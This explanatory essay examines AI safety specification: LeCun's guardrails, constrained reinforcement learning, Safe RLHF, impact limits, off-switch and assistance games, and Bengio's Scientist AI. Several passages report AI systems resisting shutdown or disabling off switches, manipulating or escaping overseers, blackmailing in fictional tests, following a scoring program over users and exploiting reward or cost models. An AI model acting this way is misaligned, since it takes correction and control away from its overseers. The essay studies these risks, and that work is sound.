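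In a conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that future machines should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A cautious planner needs this ability, but LeCun was describing curiosity. He said that a machine unsure of an action's outcome should take the action and learn from the result, as infants do when they throw toys from a high chair. That works for learning about gravity but is dangerous for learning whether a chemical is poisonous. To block dangerous experiments, the guardrails would have to rely on the same world model that the experiments are meant to improve.

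Byrnes raises a related objection to the other instincts in the 2022 paper. A machine that avoids a low battery has a reason to make sure people cannot refuse to recharge it. It might sweet-talk them, or arrange to recharge itself without permission. Curiosity gives it a reason to escape people who might leave it with nothing new to do. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks the machine may need curiosity to learn at all. He adds that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. Treating the machine kindly would not be enough either, because it would return the kindness only while that served its goals.

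LeCun expects to have time for such problems because, he said in the 2025 interview, machines at the level of a rat or a cat will come before human-level AI. When he made his usual comparison with aviation to TIME, its editors added a note that the trial and error behind air safety had killed thousands of passengers. Byrnes objects to building the machines first and making them safe along the way. He compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, and argues that researchers should stop all other work on it until they know how to make the species care about people or stay under human control.

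Simple machines would be useful for testing some guardrails. Researchers could use a rat-level robot to test a limit on force, but not a guardrail against deception, because the robot could not tell a convincing lie.

### Should AI have goals at all?

In February 2026, LeCun defended his design against a nearly opposite proposal from Bengio, who argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that telling AI systems to be helpful and harmless is not enough. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio proposed systems that predict the world without goals of their own, and people would decide how to use the predictions.

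LeCun disagreed with the premise in a post quoted in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," he wrote. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but argued that this is because they lack objectives and so merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted engineers to give AI systems goals and build them so that they must fulfill those goals and obey the guardrails.

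Some evidence supports part of LeCun's diagnosis. Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail in fictional dilemmas largely to habits learned from ordinary text. But o3 became more likely to follow the scoring program instead of the user as its reward training progressed, so training toward an objective can also make a model less trustworthy.

LeCun's argument depends mostly on the word "must". An engineer can build a planner that always minimizes its costs, and in that sense it must obey the guardrails. But this design only guarantees that the planner obeys the costs as written, based on the future it predicts. In the table above, for example, the robot that locks the door obeys its guardrail perfectly.

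Bengio's position is less absolute than LeCun's summary of it. He told 80,000 Hours that developers could start with a predictor that has no goals, then use it to build an agent with guarantees similar to the predictor's. So both men expect to end up with machines that act. They disagree about whether safety should come from the machine's goals or from an honest predictor underneath them, though LeCun's guardrails would need accurate predictions of harm in either case.

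LeCun now has a company where he can try his approach. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) reports that Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is based in Paris and will focus on world models. LeCun told Manyika that he was working entirely on systems that find abstract descriptions of the world and use them to make predictions. This work could improve the predictions that guardrails depend on, but it does not address how to specify the guardrails. He still defends them publicly by appealing to the logic of the design, not to experiments with a machine that has them.

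### Guardrails outside the machine

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), two of LeCun's colleagues at New York University, argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible. They instead want legislation and monitoring by companies to limit how people use AI and to prevent foreseeable harms. They base this on several years of building DBOT, a system of cooperating AI agents that estimates what companies are worth. Their pessimism is about current AI, so it does not directly refute a design that nobody has yet built at scale.

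LeCun accepts outside controls for some systems. When an interviewer objected in 2025 that aviation is regulated far more tightly than AI, he answered that medical and driver-assistance systems also need testing and government approval before deployment. He thought chatbots didn't need this because they posed little risk of major harm. Yet a year later he blamed the Hugging Face attack on sandboxes, which are also outside controls.

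An outside control can work even if the machine does not recognize harm. If the law required a second off switch in the hallway, the coffee robot would gain nothing by locking the kitchen door, whatever its cost function left out. The lie would still work, because a person who believed it would not use either switch.

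## What does constrained optimization guarantee?

A penalty for harm works only if it outweighs what the system gains by causing the harm, so LeCun's guardrails would need heavier penalties for more valuable tasks. Constrained optimization replaces the penalty with a limit. Designers decide how much of a harm they will accept, and the system looks for the best way to do its task within that limit. Researchers have proved useful theorems about this approach, but they cover only the harm designers chose to measure.

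### A limit instead of a fine

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it as an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions added. A cost function has the same form as a reward function but counts something that designers want to limit, such as accidents. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

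maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Each cost can have its own limit.

Suppose a company is training driverless delivery vans. Driving fast earns $10,000 a week and causes an average of 0.3 accidents a week. Driving slowly earns $6,000 and causes none. The company sets a limit of 0.1 accidents a week on average. Always driving fast would break the limit, but driving fast in a randomly chosen third of weeks and slowly in the rest meets it and earns an average of about $7,330 a week. No other policy within the limit earns more.

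The vans could avoid accidents altogether, but the optimizer selects a policy that causes as many as the limit allows, because accepting more accidents permits more fast driving. If each accident really does 50 units of harm to society, the best policy within the limit is worth only 7.33 − 5 = 2.33, while driving slowly is worth 6. The company should have set the limit at zero, so a limit can be misspecified too.

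To find such a policy, programs usually turn the limit back into a fine and adjust the fine as they learn. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, still describes this as the typical approach. The program looks for the policy π that maximizes the smallest value that

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

can take for any λ of zero or more. This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ, the multiplier, is the fine per accident. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes its score as low as one likes, so the policy cannot win. If a policy keeps to the limit, its lowest score is at least its return, and a multiplier of zero gives exactly that.

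In the van example, the multiplier is 13.3. At that fine, driving fast is worth 10 − 0.3 × 13.3 = 6, the same as driving slowly, so any mix of the two is equally good. The multiplier also measures how much the limit reduces the company's earnings, since raising the limit by 0.01 accidents would let the vans earn another 0.133. It does not measure how bad an accident is, because it depends only on the limit and on what the vans can earn.

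A fixed fine cannot reliably produce this mixture. The vans always drive fast at a fine of 13 and always drive slowly at 14. Achiam and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint heavily. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

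A fixed fine can also go out of date. If delivery prices double, fast driving earns 20 and slow driving 12, and a fine of 14 no longer deters fast driving. Under the limit, the vans still drive fast a third of the time, and the multiplier doubles. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced test tasks for this kind of training, describes the advantage as being that "we pick outcomes" and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm.

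Training still has to find the right fine, and the vans can have many accidents in the meantime. Suppose the fine starts at zero and, after each week of training, changes by ten times the difference between that week's accident rate and the limit. The vans drive fast for seven weeks while the fine climbs to 14. They then drive slowly for a week, the fine drops to 13, and they speed up again. From then on they drive fast one week in three, which keeps their average accident rate at the limit. But during the first seven weeks, they cause accidents at three times the permitted rate.

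### Harm that no sensor records

Now suppose the vans learn a third way to drive. They cut in front of other cars, which then swerve and crash into each other. This earns 9 a week and causes 0.5 accidents, but the company counts only collisions that involve one of its vans, so it records zero accidents.

| | Earnings | Measured accidents | Actual accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit: always drive fast | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
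| Best mix of fast and slow driving | 7.33 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Best mix once cutting in is available | 9.33 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The optimizer drops slow driving and, two-thirds of the time, has the vans cut in. The measured accident rate stays at the limit, but there are more accidents than if the company had set no limit. Without a limit, the vans would have had no reason to cut in, because fast driving earned more. In the company's records, the change looks like pure improvement. Earnings have risen, the limit still holds, and the multiplier has fallen from 13.3 to 3.3, as if safety now cost less in lost earnings.

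Once someone notices the other crashes, the company can include them in the objective, and the vans go back to mixing fast and slow driving. LeCun would expect this, but Russell would reply that the company has only ruled out one more bad way of meeting the objective.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, discuss the criticism that constraints merely move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that developers can learn cost functions from human judgments, just as they learn reward functions. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. This is a good reason to keep prohibitions separate from rewards, because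 each project that uses a list of prohibitions can improve it for the next, although anything still missing from the list will be missing from every later project too.

In one of Ray and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding dangerous areas. The scene also contains a vase, but the robot is not penalized for hitting it. The robot could obey the constraint on dangerous areas perfectly and still knock over the vase, as the cleaning robot does in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Ray and colleagues left out the penalty deliberately, and a harder version of the task includes it, but the robot's safety score would be the same if they had left it out by accident.

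### Keeping within the limit while learning

A robot that learns in a factory can injure someone before the fine has reached the right level. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. At each update, the program estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the cost. It then chooses the change that improves the return most without raising the estimated cost above the limit. The new policy must also stay within a set distance δ of the old one (the "trust region"), because the estimates become unreliable further away.

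They proved that if an update solves this problem exactly, the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. For each state, one can calculate how much the new policy's next action would change the expected future cost if the old policy then took over again. ε is the largest of these changes.

The bound is often too loose to be reassuring. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, but the theorem allows an excess of 140 over the limit. Keeping the guaranteed excess to 1 or less would require a δ of about half a millionth, and the program would learn extremely slowly. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates with a strict guarantee would be too small in practice. Their working algorithm therefore uses approximations, includes a recovery step for when it breaks the limit,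 and can add a safety margin based on the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state.

In their experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training. The method with a gradually adjusted penalty usually brought costs close to the limit eventually, but often over- or undercorrected first. For example, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, after which its costs rose faster than the penalty could.

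### Guarantees at every step

Control engineers can prove something stronger for machines whose physics they know. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a method that keeps a system inside a set of safe states at all times, not just on average. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may use only commands for which

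rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

For example, suppose a factory robot must not cross a painted line. Let h be its distance from the line in meters, and let α(h) = h. The robot may then approach at up to 2 meters per second from 2 meters away, at up to half a meter per second from half a meter away, and not at all once it reaches the line. If the robot's usual program issues a command that would break this rule, the controller substitutes the nearest permitted command. Ames and colleagues present a theorem that any suitably smooth controller obeying such a rule keeps the system inside the safe set. They also show that the rule is not needlessly strict, because a rule of this kind exists whenever the safe set is closed and bounded, has a well-behaved edge,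 and some controller can keep the system inside it.

The proof assumes that engineers know how the robot responds to commands. Suppose the floor slopes, adding a drift of 0.2 meters per second toward the line to whatever speed the controller commands. The robot will cross the line and come to rest 20 centimeters on the wrong side, where the controller's command to retreat balances the drift. This is still much better than rolling on indefinitely. Ames and colleagues point out that the rule pushes a system back toward the safe region if noise or modeling errors force it out.

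*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for systems that make discrete choices. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The paper's examples include rules that a water tank must never fall below 1 liter and that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Engineers also supply a simplified model of the environment. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment and works out which states allow the system to keep the rules whatever the environment does. The resulting shield blocks any action that would lead out of those states.

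Suppose water can leave the tank at up to 2 liters per second and nothing refills it. Opening the valve may release 6 liters before anyone can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds less than 7. With 5 liters in the tank, opening the valve would break no rule for the first two seconds, but by then it would be too late to prevent a violation. For the same reason, a shielded car brakes while it still has room to stop before a cliff.

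A shield works from the start of training, and engineers do not need to understand the learning program it constrains. It can prevent harm even when the reward is badly misspecified, provided the rules cover that harm. The simplified model of the environment can be crude, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. If water can actually leave at 3 liters per second, a tank that starts with 7 liters will be empty before the valve closes.

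These are the best guarantees any of the remedies offers, and they suit LeCun's comparison with engineering. Engineers can mathematically specify a distance from a line or a minimum water level, but nobody has written a function that is positive whenever an assistant is being honest, or a reliable model of how a person will respond to its advice.

### A cost model for language models

Developers of language models can instead learn the cost from people's judgments. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety judgments. They then trained a language model to maximize the reward while keeping the cost below a limit, using a penalty that adjusted during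 training.

Judgments were more consistent when workers rated helpfulness and safety separately. Pairs of workers agreed 69 percent of the time about helpfulness and 67 percent about safety, compared with 62 percent for a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties for harm, from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and people also found the answers more helpful.

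Most of this success comes from combining constrained optimization with test-and-fix iteration. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. The evaluation used prompts written for the same 14 categories, prompts from public datasets, and some prompts from the attacks. The 2.45 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

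Dai and colleagues give each answer a cost, which is positive if the answer is harmful. They originally wanted every answer to every prompt to meet the limit, but that is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. If nine answers score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the very harmful answer. Developers can set a stricter limit, but if most answers are safe enough, they can still offset a dangerous one.

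The cost model also makes mistakes. Its predictions matched the workers' safety labels on 96 percent of test answers in the first round, but on only about 85 percent in each of the next two, after the researchers began adding prompts from their attacks. A language model trained against it can learn to exploit these errors, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and extends the method to try to provide that guarantee. Even a perfect statistical guarantee would apply only to the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm.

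### Results on the test tasks

Ray and colleagues compared methods on the 18 Safety Gym tasks that include hazards, in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching obstacles. The method with the strongest theoretical guarantee was not the best at enforcing limits. The table gives results relative to PPO, a standard learning method with no limit, and its last column shows how far the average cost exceeded the limit.

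| Method | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with an adjustable fine | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with an adjustable fine | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The adjustable fines nearly eliminated the excess but sacrificed two-thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also more than half of the excess. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) also found that CPO missed its limit in all four tasks tested, and attributed this to approximation errors. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't describe the approximate program that people have the computing power to run.

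Methods have improved since. *RECREG*, published in October 2026, tested a shield that relies on a recovery policy to keep a learning system safe. These are its results on the Safety Gym task in which a simple robot must reach a series of goals. AMBS is an earlier shielding method.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no limit | 22.2 | 0.056 |
| Adjustable fine (augmented Lagrangian) | 19.1 | 0.011 |
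| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.005 |
| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.004 |

RECREG removed 91 percent of the violations and reduced the return by 22 percent, a far better trade-off than the one available in 2019. The remaining violations would not include any broken vases, because hitting the vase does not count as a violation in the standard form of this task.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) reported a better balance of safety and reward than competing methods on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, but no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compared methods on practical planning problems from operations research. CPO was never the best on these either, and the leading method combined a trust region with an adjustable penalty.

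These failures show how hard it is to meet a limit even when it is correct. They don't come from misspecification, since the researchers wrote the costs themselves and measured success by the same costs. One reason for the difficulty is that the robot has to learn how its world works. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem as keeping the expected cost below the limit under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A policy that meets the limit in the learner's model may therefore exceed it under the true dynamics.

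### When an average is not enough

Limits on expected cost also treat very different risks as equal. Suppose one fleet of vans has a single minor accident in 10 percent of weeks, while another has a 100-car pileup in 0.1 percent of weeks. Both average 0.1 accidents a week, so both meet the limit in the earlier example.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that designers can instead limit a measure of rare, extreme costs, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average cost in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 percent of weeks. It is 1 accident for the first fleet and 10 for the second, because a tenth of the second fleet's worst weeks have 100 accidents and the rest have none. A CVaR limit of 2 would allow the first fleet and rule out the second.

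*SteinGate* (2026) describes a method that focuses on such extremes. In tests with speed limits, simulated walking and running robots trained with it quickly learned to stay within the limits while still moving at competitive speeds. CPO's costs varied widely and often exceeded the limit.

However, designers need to know about rare disasters before they can limit them. If a pileup happens in one week out of 1,000, a company that tests its vans for 500 weeks has a 61 percent chance of never seeing one. If it sees none, it will estimate the CVaR as zero. Limits on average harm are reasonable for frequent, minor harms such as scratched furniture, where losses even out and data are plentiful. They are least suitable for the harms that worry Russell, which might happen only once.

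### Leaving everything else alone

Since designers cannot list every harm, they might tell a machine to change nothing except what its task mentions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works in their model of a robot with an incomplete proxy. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, given the current level of the others, and the robot keeps those others fixed, then any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2).

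The recommender example again starts with the same invented values of 2 each for ad revenue and engagement, and 6 each for content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing only revenue and engagement lowered utility from 16 to 14.1. If the system has to leave diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.74 each. Utility then rises to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20.

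The result depends on the starting point, because the rule prevents harm but also preserves existing problems. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the system has already used all its resources and can't improve anything without reducing diversity or well-being. Utility stays at 16, even though people would prefer to trade some well-being for more revenue.

Putting the rule into practice is harder because, as Neth objects, designers would have to keep things they cannot measure from changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is fundamentally difficult to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They cite research that tries to avoid this problem by limiting a machine's total effect on the world. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, for example, propose penalizing the machine heavily if the future becomes very different from what it would have been without the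 machine.

This requires a way to measure difference, though not a list of harms. A measure that counted affected objects would penalize a robot more for sweeping a floor, which moves thousands of specks of dust, than for breaking a vase. Designers therefore have to specify that vases matter more than dust, and make similar judgments about everything else the machine might affect. If they set the total allowed change low enough to be safe under any measure, the machine can't do anything important, since even curing a disease changes the future a great deal. Some methods for limiting optimization instead penalize departures from a trusted policy. This avoids measuring changes in the world, but it restricts new behavior whether or not it is harmful.

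Another general rule would allow a machine to take only actions it can undo. Ray and colleagues accept this as a useful rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, it would prevent a surgical robot from removing an appendix.

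## Does making the machine uncertain about its objective remove the problem?

Limits, guardrails and repairs all leave the machine with an objective that it treats as correct. In *Human Compatible*, Russell instead proposed machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out not knowing what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat a request for coffee as evidence about what someone wants, not as a complete objective.

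The assistance game formalizes this idea. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. Its reward depends on the true θ, so it gains nothing by fooling the person into approving of its work.

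*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a reward that someone has written down. Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths, and writes a reward that works in all the places she has in mind, none of which contains lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it drives in. If it treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, it can work out that she would have written the same thing whether or not she minded lava, so the reward is no evidence of how she feels about it. The robot therefore treats the value of lava as unknown, which avoids Russell's complaint that a machine with a fixed objective treats whatever the objective omits as worthless.

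However, uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If lava seems as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and a robot that cannot find out more will drive through it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine with no way to learn about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that the reward equaled the average. The robot therefore also needs either extra caution or a person it can ask.

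### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, asked whether a robot uncertain about its objective would let a person switch it off. In their game, a robot considering an action can go ahead without permission (for example, by disabling its switch), switch itself off, or defer to the person. To defer, it announces its plan and waits for the person to allow the action or press the switch.

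Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without permission | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is better by 4 because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Being switched off was simply a loss for the coffee robot, but for this one it is evidence that the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

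Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. So refusing to defer can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10(1 − e), so deferring gains it nothing even when the person's judgment is perfect and loses value otherwise. Between these cases, a robot that gives the action a probability p of being good defers only when e is below 1 − p. At p = 0.99, it defers only if the person is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The robot is designed to learn, and its incentive to defer therefore weakens as the design works. This is harmless if what the robot has learned is correct.

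Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

### When the machine is uncertain about the wrong things

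A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences still relies on other assumptions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) looks at what happens when programmers get those assumptions wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that the programmers have reversed a sign, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

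The faulty robot is properly uncertain about θ, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. Disaster follows 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, while the person can gain at most 1.45 from all the other cases. Programmers do make this kind of mistake. A reversed sign led OpenAI's early language model to write nothing but sexually explicit text.

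Carey then gives the robot a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. The rule fails if the faulty robot knows about it and can avoid the place where the person can give the order. Carey still concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, because people need the shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong. This is a good argument against relying on the off-switch theorem, which holds only if the rest of the machine's reasoning is sound.

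*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a machine from deferring to a human, even without a bug. A robot assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. But Alice might mislead Rob by mumbling, lying or deceiving herself. If she does so with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. The threshold is so low because a mistaken refusal loses Alice 45 on average, compared with only 5 for a mistaken booking.

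Rob could also ask Alice and then ignore her answer. If her error rate were 2 percent, he would book the hotel whatever she said. He still loses nothing by hearing her answer, but whether to act on it is a separate choice. The two look alike in the theorem only because it assumes that Alice is never wrong.

If Rob's prior is accurate, overruling Alice serves her best. Neth objects that designers who cannot write down the right reward presumably cannot write down the right prior either. A wrong prior matters more when the consequences are permanent, as in Russell's own example of stopping climate change by a method that turns the sky orange forever.

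Neth also doubts that real machines will always have reason to learn. The mathematics assumes that a machine maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine built to give extra weight to worst cases can have good reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Proofs with realistic assumptions might therefore guarantee very little.

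### A model of people is a specification too

A machine can infer people's wants from their actions only if it has a theory of how those wants produce the actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without assumptions about how a person is irrational, a machine can learn nothing about the person's reward. If someone keeps losing at chess, for example, the same moves could come from a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

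In the off-switch game, the robot's theory of the person is one number, e, the person's assumed error rate. Suppose the person's actual error rate is 10 percent and the person blocks the action. If the designers set e to 0.1, the robot lowers its probability that the action is good from 60 to 14 percent. If they set e to 0.5, the robot treats the block as a coin toss and stays at 60 percent. This second robot would not have deferred in the first place, because deferring to a coin toss is worth only 1. Both robots have the same prior about the action, but the second has a misspecified model of the person.

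Formal work on assistance games, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), usually also assumes that the person knows the robot's prior. Someone who does not know what the robot already believes cannot tell which hints it needs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concedes that this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, but defends the general approach by proving that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about its objective. Carey's and Neth's examples show that uncertainty may not be enough, but they give no reason to make the robot certain of its objective again.

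Defenders can also answer that evidence corrects a bad prior. Suppose a person dislikes some kind of action, but the robot gives this only a 1 percent probability, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. Each independent objection multiplies the odds by 9, so three objections raise them from 1:99 to 729:99, or about 88 percent. A fixed objective would not have changed. But a robot that starts out this confident does not wait for permission, so people must be able to object while it works. And if the prior gives the truth no probability, no number of objections will help. This is true of Carey's robot, which gives no probability to its formula having the wrong sign.

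### Building houses with a stranger

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a Minecraft task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

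An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because the blocks it placed were usually wrong. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and had a separate planner use these predictions to choose a move. Working with a simulated person, the new assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's block changes from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In one example, the assistant built walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

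The choice of human model mattered when Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. Those that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players poorly and built much faster than real players did. The best assistants trained with simulated builders that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. This confirms that designers can misspecify the person, but it also shows an advantage of moving the problem from the objective to the model of behavior. Engineers can compare that model with recordings, whereas they have no recording of the true objective. The check is incomplete because, as with the chess player, two models can predict the same moves and imply opposite wishes.

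The machine in the experiment did not know the blueprint, but it did know that people wanted the house to match one, so the form of the objective was fixed and correct. To help the standard algorithm learn, the researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This reward was misspecified, and they noted that it could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

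For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses a prompted language model as the user to help assistants decide when to ask a question. Clarifying questions can prevent many ordinary misunderstandings. But the simulated user and the judge are both proxies, and an assistant trained hard against them could learn to exploit either.

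*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly can efficiently learn to get, on average, at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718) of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The result assumes that the person follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, a measurement that designers usually lack.

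A simpler approach makes a machine cautious wherever its reward looks unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several internal estimates disagree, or when simulated human raters do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small test environments. The method assumes that the reward is badly wrong only where there is disagreement. If every rater forgets about the river below the dam, they will agree, and the method will not make the machine cautious.

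### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio's remedy is to build a machine that has no preferences about what happens, not even uncertain ones. He calls the design Scientist AI and founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the machine to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, so the design leaves out the goals and restricts the means.

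Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. Software labels the training text so that claims are recorded as claims. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the company said on this date that the bridge is safe", and whether it is safe remains an open question.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all this evidence.
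3. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, puts questions to the predictor and uses the answers. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, it asks how likely specific harms are, and it holds back if going ahead would raise the risk too much.

Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Suppose it forecasts a bank run, and the forecast frightens depositors into starting one. If developers then trained it on news of the run, they would reward it for a disaster it helped cause. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on a fixed set of data.

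Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that training does not favor them. With invented numbers, if a plan needs ten underestimates and each has an independent 5 percent chance, all ten will occur together about once in 10 trillion cases. If all ten depend on the same gap in the data, the chance is 5 percent. The proof does not cover the second case because it measures safety against what can be inferred from the data. It also excludes deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the labeling software must do but have not yet provided an algorithm for it.

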